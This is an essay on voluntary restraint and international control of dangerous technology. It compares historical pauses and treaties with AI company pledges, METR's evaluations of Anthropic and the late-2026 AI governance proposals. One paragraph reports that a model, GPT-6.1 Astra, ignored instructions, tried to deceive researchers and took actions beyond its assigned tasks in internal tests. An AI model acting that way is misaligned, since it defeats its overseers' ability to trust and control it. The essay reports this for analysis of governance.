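METR's first results from inside Anthropic reveal more about the company's speed. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same report. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speedup, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

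The difference matters because companies tie extra precautions to thresholds. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other AI developers, which may well be true. But a company has a good reason to keep such information secret whether it wants the whole industry to slow down or wants to stay ahead.

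#### What the companies had done by December

OpenAI did hold back at least one model. In August it said it was slowing Astra's development because of cybersecurity worries, then launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. At the end of that month it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

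Altman also put off OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could make "confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November. In a leaked prospectus, the company had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, Basu reports.

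Anthropic's record on outside testing was mixed too. Three days before Amodei's essay appeared, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

Google and Meta had signed the White House accord. In February and March, they had also joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). So outside evaluators had seen unreleased models at all four companies months before Amodei asked for such access. The September pledges were for deeper and more permanent access.

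### An early success or just talk?

A supporter of the companies can point out that they acted quickly. The biologists took seven months to get from Berg's letter to Asilomar, and NIH's rules took another 16. Within ten weeks of Amodei's essay, evaluators were working at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four groups of its own, though no law required any of this. The leaders of rival companies had also said publicly that they wanted to slow down, which makes it easier for each to believe that the others might.

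The promises are also specific enough for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz could compare OpenAI's agreements with Altman's pledges and show where the agreements fell short. METR could publish an unwelcome judgment about Anthropic's threshold, which is better evidence of METR's independence than praise would have been. OpenAI also gave up a product launch in a very competitive market.

But most of these actions did little to slow the companies. A company can let an evaluator observe its work and still race. OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold back a model that deceived its own researchers, because customers would not want it either. The accord set no limit on the rate of progress, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI committed to one while waiting for the others.

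We can estimate how much companies would have to slow down to achieve Amodei's aim. Suppose that at the current pace, models will reach a dangerous level in two years. To gain one extra year, the leading companies would have to cut their average pace by a third. To gain two, they would have to halve it. If AI has doubled the speed of their research, halving the pace would only return them to the speed they would have had without it. Delaying one model by a few months while training continues would gain far less time, especially if a rival releases something similar.

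So far the episode seems to have produced progress on monitoring but mostly talk about restraint. Restraint may still follow, because companies may need monitoring before they will trust one another enough to slow down. But the same evidence would also fit companies that wanted credit for caution without slowing down. We could begin to tell which explanation is right if the evaluators found that a company was moving more slowly than it could, even though this risked its lead.

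### Few, visible and dependent on the same money?

A common explanation for Asilomar's success is that appeals for restraint work when the people involved are few, can observe one another, and depend on the same funder or employer. The seven appeals or pauses in these four episodes can test that explanation.

| Appeal or pause | How many could refuse? | Could others see a refusal? | Common funder or employer? | What happened |
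|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A handful of laboratories | Yes, on publication | No | Failed within three months |
| Fission, from 1940 | Most American physicists in the field | Yes, editors saw papers first | Increasingly, the government | Mostly held |
| DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Usually, except in secret programmes | Mostly public funders in each country | Held for seven months, then became rules |
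| Flu, 2012 | A few laboratories | Usually | Partly, NIH | Held for about a year |
| Flu funding, 2014 | Federally funded laboratories | Usually | Yes, the US government | Lasted three years, with exemptions |
| AI, 2023 | A few leading companies | Only partly | No | No leading company paused |
| AI, 2026 | A few leading companies | Partly, and better with evaluators | No | More monitoring, no common limit on speed |

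Having only a few participants, as with the leading AI companies, doesn't seem to be enough to make voluntary restraint work. The physicists of 1939 were few, most of them knew one another, and everyone could see a refusal as soon as it appeared in print. They still failed to hold back, while a larger group of biologists succeeded.

Knowing what others are doing helps if people can act on it. When the physicists at Columbia saw that the French had refused to hold back and had published, they no longer had anything to gain from silence, so they published too. In 1940 the editors saw each paper in time to stop it. An evaluator inside an AI company can discover that the company is speeding up before it releases anything, but at present can only report this, and parts of the report may be missing.

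A common funder is the factor that best fits the results. All four appeals that held had one, at least in part, and the three without one failed or have yet to produce a common limit. But there are only seven cases, and they differ in other ways. The biologists and flu researchers gave up a narrow set of experiments for a limited time, and could do other work. The AI companies would have to slow down their main business, perhaps for years, with valuations of a trillion dollars or more at stake. These cases can't show whether a common funder would have been enough to overcome an incentive that large.

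These four cases are also not a random sample. People remember Asilomar because it worked, and have probably forgotten many private requests that failed. Some successful appeals may be just as obscure, since an experiment that nobody does leaves little trace.

The funders' rules resulted partly from an appeal by Berg and his colleagues, who asked NIH to write them. This fits Parfit's expectation that political solutions would need people willing to act first for moral reasons. Amodei and the 1,171 employees have asked governments for something similar.

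AI companies do have common sources of money and equipment, but those suppliers have different interests from NIH. Many of the companies buy their chips from Nvidia, which earns more when its customers build faster. An investor could withdraw money from a reckless developer as easily as NIH could withdraw a grant. But NIH depends on a Congress elected by people who might have been the victims of an escaped microbe, while an investor shares in the AI company's profits and would suffer no more from a worldwide disaster than anyone else.

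## What global institutions would have to do

The National Institutes of Health could stop an experiment by withdrawing the grant that paid for it. But no single body funds all the world's dangerous work, and a government that wants a weapon can pay for it itself. A global institution would need some other leverage over the people who take the risks, and people disagree about how strong that leverage must be. Bostrom argues that the institution should be able to make any state comply in the most serious cases. Others would start with compulsory insurance, or a treaty and inspectors.

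### Seven tasks

In the 100-party example, each party gains by doing something that endangers the rest. An institution set up to stop them would have seven tasks:

1. Bring in every party able to do the harm. A laboratory that moves to a country outside the agreement can still cause the whole disaster.
2. Define the forbidden act, and update the definition as the technology changes.
3. Detect violations, including secret ones.
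4. Make a violation cost more than it gains.
5. Decide how to respond without giving the violator a veto.
6. Act before the harm occurs.
7. Stay under control, so that officials can't turn their powers to other ends.

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, addressed most of this list in June 1946, when he presented a new United Nations commission with his government's plan for controlling atomic energy. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. He proposed an international authority that would run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry.

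For the second task, Baruch thought the authority should keep re-examining the line between dangerous and harmless work, and do its own research on explosives so that it knew enough to draw the line. The 2001 Stockholm Convention shows what can happen without such a power. It banned 12 long-lasting pollutants, and its members later voted to add others, but each state could decline the additions. Of 20 new substances, Australia had accepted none, India eight and China 11, according to *Treaty Amendment Procedures*. Under a similar treaty on dangerous research, each state could reject the new bans it found most inconvenient.

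A good definition also makes violations easier to detect. If companies may enrich uranium for power stations but not for bombs, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for. Under Baruch's plan, only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, so finding a plant run by anyone else would be a warning in itself.

Inspection, debate and response must together take less time than a violator needs to succeed. Baruch estimated that a state which seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. If inspectors visited every six months, governments argued for three months, and the response took another four, the response could come a month too late. This was one reason Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block a penalty, including one against itself.

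### How large a penalty?

A penalty deters a calculating party if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what the party would gain. Let *q* be the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. In the notation used for the 100 parties, a violation doesn't pay when

*qF* > *b* − *pL/N*.

Each party gains 10 by acting but expects to lose 1 from the added risk of disaster, so the product must exceed 9.

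| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 30% | 30 |
| 5% | 180 |
| 1% | 900 |

A laboratory that has only 500 in assets can't pay the last of these penalties, so no fine will deter it if inspectors catch one violation in a hundred.

The rule also requires somebody to impose the penalty. If inspectors detect 30% of violations but governments agree to punish only half of those, the chance of punishment is 15% and the penalty must exceed 60. If a party can veto its own punishment, its chance of being punished is zero, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

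Long projects are easier to deter than short ones. If inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret programme that takes five years, they have an 83% chance of finding it before it finishes. A penalty of 11 would then be enough to deter it. But inspectors would have very little time to find a single experiment that takes a week.

### When one violation is too many

Deterrence makes violations rare but doesn't end them, which isn't good enough if a single undetected act can destroy civilisation.

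An institution that is impressive by ordinary standards could still fail to prevent every violation. Suppose the threat of punishment deters each of 100 parties in 99 years out of 100, and inspectors stop nine in ten of the remaining attempts before they do any harm. Each party would have only a 0.1% chance per year of carrying out the forbidden act, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so would be about 10% in one year and 63% in ten.

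The people most likely to commit a fatal act are also the hardest to deter. If an act were certain to cause the disaster, each party's own share of the loss would be 100 and its gain only 10, so an ordinary selfish party would hold back without any penalty. Those who went ahead would be mistaken about the danger, want the disaster, or expect an enormous gain. A fine set to deter a party that gains 10 would not stop any of them.

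To prevent such acts, an institution has to control the materials or equipment they require. Baruch called tight control of uranium and thorium the keystone of his plan, because nobody can make an atomic bomb without them. Bostrom suggests that governments could similarly restrict machines that make DNA to a few closely monitored companies, which would make DNA to order. Inspectors would then have to watch a few suppliers instead of thousands of customers. This approach fails if a danger needs no scarce material or equipment, and the remaining options then begin to look like the surveillance that critics of strong global governance fear.

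### Four strengths of institution

The main options differ in which tasks they perform. This table puts them in order from weakest to strongest.

| Task | Liability and insurance | Matching national laws | Treaty with inspections and penalties | Authority with its own powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring everyone in | Only where courts can reach them | Only in states that pass and enforce the law | If staying out costs more than joining | Only if the great powers agree to create it |
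| Define the act | Sets a price on risk instead | Each legislature does so | In the treaty, which is slow to change | The authority can revise the line |
| Detect it | Mostly after an accident | National inspectors | International inspectors | Inspectors and control of materials |
| Make it costly | Premiums, charges and damages | Fines and prison | Sanctions by other members | Penalties fixed in advance |
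| Avoid a veto | Yes, if courts are independent | No, if the government is the violator | Depends on the voting rules | Yes, if its charter says so |
| Act in time | Only by discouraging risk beforehand | Often, against private parties | Sometimes | Most likely |
| Stay under control | Courts and voters | Courts and voters | Members can leave | Hardest |

Stronger institutions do more to stop a reckless state, but states are less willing to create them, and more people would suffer if someone captured them.

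### Making laboratories pay in advance

The lightest option lets laboratories take risks as long as they pay for them. Farquhar and colleagues proposed insurance or an advance charge for the riskiest biological research. They would make laboratories liable for accidents even when nobody could prove negligence, which would have let the farmers claim compensation after the Pirbright leak.

Farquhar and colleagues' model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made American nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents and required them to buy as much insurance as the market would sell. Under a later version, the operators together must cover more than $10 billion beyond their individual policies. They don't have to set this money aside, so the whole industry carries a large uninsured risk. Farquhar and colleagues think catastrophe bonds might be safer. Investors in these bonds put up the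 money beforehand and lose it if a specified disaster happens.

Since no insurer could cover a global pandemic, the law would have to cap liability. Capped liability can still deter a laboratory. In the 100-party example, an insurer liable for at most 2,000 of the 10,000 in damage would charge at least 20 for a 1% risk. This exceeds the laboratory's net gain of 9, so the laboratory would still hold back. With a cap of 500, the premium could be as low as 5, and the laboratory would buy insurance and go ahead. Even the higher cap would not stop a laboratory that gained 50.

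Insurance suits accidents better than misuse. If a terrorist used a method from a published paper, a court might never settle who should pay. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a study for the American government found the risk of misuse from some flu research to be at least as large as the risk of accidents. A charge based on an official estimate of the risk avoids the dispute over who should pay, because the laboratory pays before anything happens and nobody has to trace the cause afterwards. But an official estimate is more open to political pressure than an insurer's, since the insurer loses money if it sets the price too low.

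Either scheme could also discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, because doing so might raise their premiums. Farquhar and colleagues would forbid insurers from raising a laboratory's premiums for reporting an accident.

Risky research might also move to countries without such a scheme. Farquhar and colleagues expect the best scientists to prefer the leading laboratories, and suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance for some types of paper. This is a clever way to reach scientists abroad without a treaty, because scientists who want credit for a discovery have to publish it. It would not constrain a secret weapons programme or a company that wanted only a product, and the private benefit is likely to be largest in these cases.

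### When national law is enough

If all the risk-takers live in one country, its government can perform most of the seven tasks with its existing police and courts, but it may not have enough reason to.

Suppose a government counts only its own residents' gains and losses. An act brings one of them a gain of 10 and costs the world an expected 100. If the residents bear a share *s* of the world's loss, the government will want to ban the act when

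*s* > *b*/(*pL*),

which is 10% in the example. If the disaster would strike everyone in the world equally, a country with 18% of the world's people, roughly the share of India or China, would expect to lose 18 and would forbid the act. The United States, with about 4%, would expect to lose 4 and would allow it. But if the disaster mainly destroyed income, the United States would bear about a quarter of the loss and would want the ban too. Larger countries thus have more reason to regulate their own laboratories, and a small country that hosts a few profitable ones has hardly any.

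National law can therefore be enough when the risk-takers sit in a few large countries, can't easily leave, and are not the governments themselves. But they often can leave easily. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that companies selling made-to-order DNA could become safe havens in any country that doesn't require them to screen orders. It proposes that all states adopt the same screening requirement. This wouldn't need a new treaty, because the Biological Weapons Convention and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis and would only need clarifying. The paper concedes that governments would find it hard to agree even on that.

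Matching national laws work best against private parties whom every government wants to stop, such as a terrorist with no state backing who orders smallpox genes. They do much less about a laboratory that makes its host country rich or well armed, because the only inspectors work for a government that shares the gain. Inspectors from outside the country have to check such a laboratory.

### Two agreements without inspectors

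The nuclear powers of the 1950s managed to stop testing bombs without a treaty, but not for long. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same, and Britain joined the offer. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva at the end of October. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped.

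The three parties refrained from testing for almost three years. Each had something to gain by resuming, since weapons designers on both sides had new bombs to try. But there were only three parties, and all could detect a large explosion in the air. Each also expected that if it resumed, the others would too. This kind of reciprocity can sustain restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The moratorium on nuclear testing had no fixed term and no penalty for breaking it. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, with tension high over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it began two days later. It set off dozens of explosions that autumn, including the largest in history. A series that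 big takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have started preparing while the talks were still going on. The Americans resumed underground testing within two weeks.

Everyone detected the violation, if it was one, but could respond only by testing as well. The moratorium still kept a good deal of fallout out of the air, and in 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

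The Biological Weapons Convention failed at an earlier step because it has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. A state that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The convention also allows work on dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes. A plant that grows anthrax to test a vaccine can look much like one that grows it for a bomb, so outsiders would have to judge what the owners intended. The Soviet government, one of the treaty's three depositaries, used this freedom to hide Biopreparat behind civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and nobody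 could make them open the site. The West learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its directors defected. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Negotiators then spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Both complaints may have been fair. Biology is hard to inspect because the same small tanks and freezers can be used for peaceful work or for weapons, and an inspection thorough enough to tell which may also give inspectors the chance to steal secrets.

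Inspectors alone don't solve the problem either. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. After ten years of bargaining, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the violation in plenty of time, but other governments could not agree on a penalty that would outweigh what a bomb was worth to North Korea's rulers.

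### Which treaties work?

Steven Hoffman's team looked for patterns across many more agreements in a 2022 review of 224 studies that had tried to measure the effects of treaties. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. Some of these may have done harm. Studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

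Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* also compares four ways of holding members to their word: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement, defined as a specific consequence such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement seemed to make treaties more effective. The other three made no measurable difference.

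Under the deterrence rule, the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. Transparency raises the chance of detection, but the expected penalty is still zero if violations go unpunished. Inspectors are still useful, because a penalty has no effect on violations that no one detects. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, probably because the injured partner can retaliate directly, as in the steel dispute. According to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, disarmament treaties need independent inspection because a country that arms in secret threatens everyone.

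The review supports Bostrom's doubt about unenforced promises, but it can't show that adding penalties to a weak treaty would make it work. Governments choose which treaties include penalties, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. Averaging results across treaties can also obscure a success such as the Montreal Protocol, with its trade ban. Many treaties had too few good studies to tell whether they worked.

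Two other findings complicate the case for a large institution with strong legal powers. Treaties from smaller negotiations had larger effects. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than five or so countries, and suggests that they may already think alike or feel more accountable to one another. The studies also found the largest effects soon after signing, before most treaties had legal force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that the negotiations themselves change how governments behave, through public attention and contact between officials. If so, even treaties work partly through persuasion. But the early peak may also mean that the effect fades, much as the Kyoto households' response to appeals did.

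The finding about small groups conflicts with the need to include everyone only if many countries can do the harm. If only three or four can, a small negotiation can include them all.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, formally offered to give them up. Its proposal came closer, at least on paper, to covering all seven tasks than any other proposal for controlling a dangerous technology.

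The plan grew out of a report that Robert Oppenheimer and a few other experts had written for the State Department that spring. They believed that inspectors alone could never keep up with a government determined to cheat, so they wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among many countries, so that no country would have all of them if the agreement collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the report relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement instead of immediate punishment.

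Baruch kept the authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added penalties that no state could veto. States would set them in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or interfering with the authority's work. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. All states would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. At the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

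Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. One was that the Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium deposits to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until near the end. If the Americans walked out halfway, they would keep their weapons and also know what the Soviet Union had. Henry Wallace, a member of President Truman's cabinet, complained that the plan asked the Russians to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

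Smaller steps can sometimes solve this problem. If two sides each have to give up something worth 10, whoever goes first risks losing 10. If they take turns giving up 1 at a time, neither is ever more than 1 behind. But a secret can't always be revealed a little at a time. Once foreign surveyors have mapped a country's uranium, the country can't make that information secret again.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have shown the Americans enough to reassure them without seeming to threaten the Soviet state. Stalin didn't want any foreign inspectors in the country.

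Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted an agreement on atomic energy very much. Many American officials thought they would keep their nuclear monopoly for years, and by mid-1946 Washington was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that a deal was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The two countries' arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

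Baruch's rule on the veto might have changed little even if both sides had accepted it. Zaidi and Dafoe say the veto was probably strategically worthless, because the only real penalty against a great power that broke the agreement was war, and no vote could stop a state from resisting. The authority could have punished a small country, but it would have depended on the American army to punish the Soviet Union.

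Zaidi and Dafoe warn against generalizing too much from a single case. They think an agreement might have been possible if the two powers had been more equally armed or had quarrelled less over Europe, or if their leaders had worried much more about the coming arms race. Still, the plan shows why an authority with its own powers is so hard to create. It has to include the strongest states, which have the most to give up and the least to fear from refusing. Baruch planned the other six tasks with some care but could not accomplish the first.

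### The AI proposals of late 2026

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list of signatories that the Government of the Netherlands published in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not include the United States, China, Google or Meta.

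The signers promised a common way of evaluating advanced models and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also agreed to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training, and governments offered whistleblowers confidential channels. These measures would all help with detection or timely action. But developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration sets no penalty for refusing. It requires strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but the most important authority for Anthropic and OpenAI is the American government, which didn't sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth, which is correct by the deterrence rule.

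Britain hopes to include more countries. It will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the "Manchester Compact" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree. It would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
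- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

An inspector could check compliance with the second and third guardrails, but the first describes a result that developers may not know how to achieve. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Taken literally, the first guardrail would forbid companies from building such systems until that proof existed. Burnham has not proposed such a ban, so the compact still does not prohibit any specific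 act.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law. A British law could do little about companies in California or Hangzhou, which is a reason to put the international agreement first. But a country that already binds its own developers gives others better evidence that it would keep a common rule.

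On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN has the widest membership of any forum, but Hoffman's team found no measurable effect from treaties negotiated through its agencies. The United States and China could also veto any penalty that needed the Security Council's approval.

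Those two governments have been talking directly. After a September summit, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". The American treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

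| Proposal | Includes the US and China? | Forbidden act? | Outside checks? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Neither | None | Yes, "where appropriate" | None |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Both, if the G20 agrees | Not yet | Planned | None announced |
| UN framework (requested) | Both, if they join | Not yet | Requested | None announced |
| US–China talks | Both | No published text | An incident channel | None announced |

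All four are at an early stage, but so were the ozone negotiations two years before the Montreal Protocol. There may be less time with AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why it should be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies build it, more of them can afford to, and outsiders can't see a training run as easily as a nuclear test. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, but nobody knows of a point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

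The problem is easier for now because there are few leading developers. If nearly all of them work in the United States and China, those two governments could cover most of the danger with national laws and an agreement to check each other's enforcement. Restricting trade or access to chips would be a better penalty for a violation than letting their own companies speed up again, which would add to the danger. The governments would first have to write down what each side's companies may not do, because otherwise neither could show that the other had broken the agreement.
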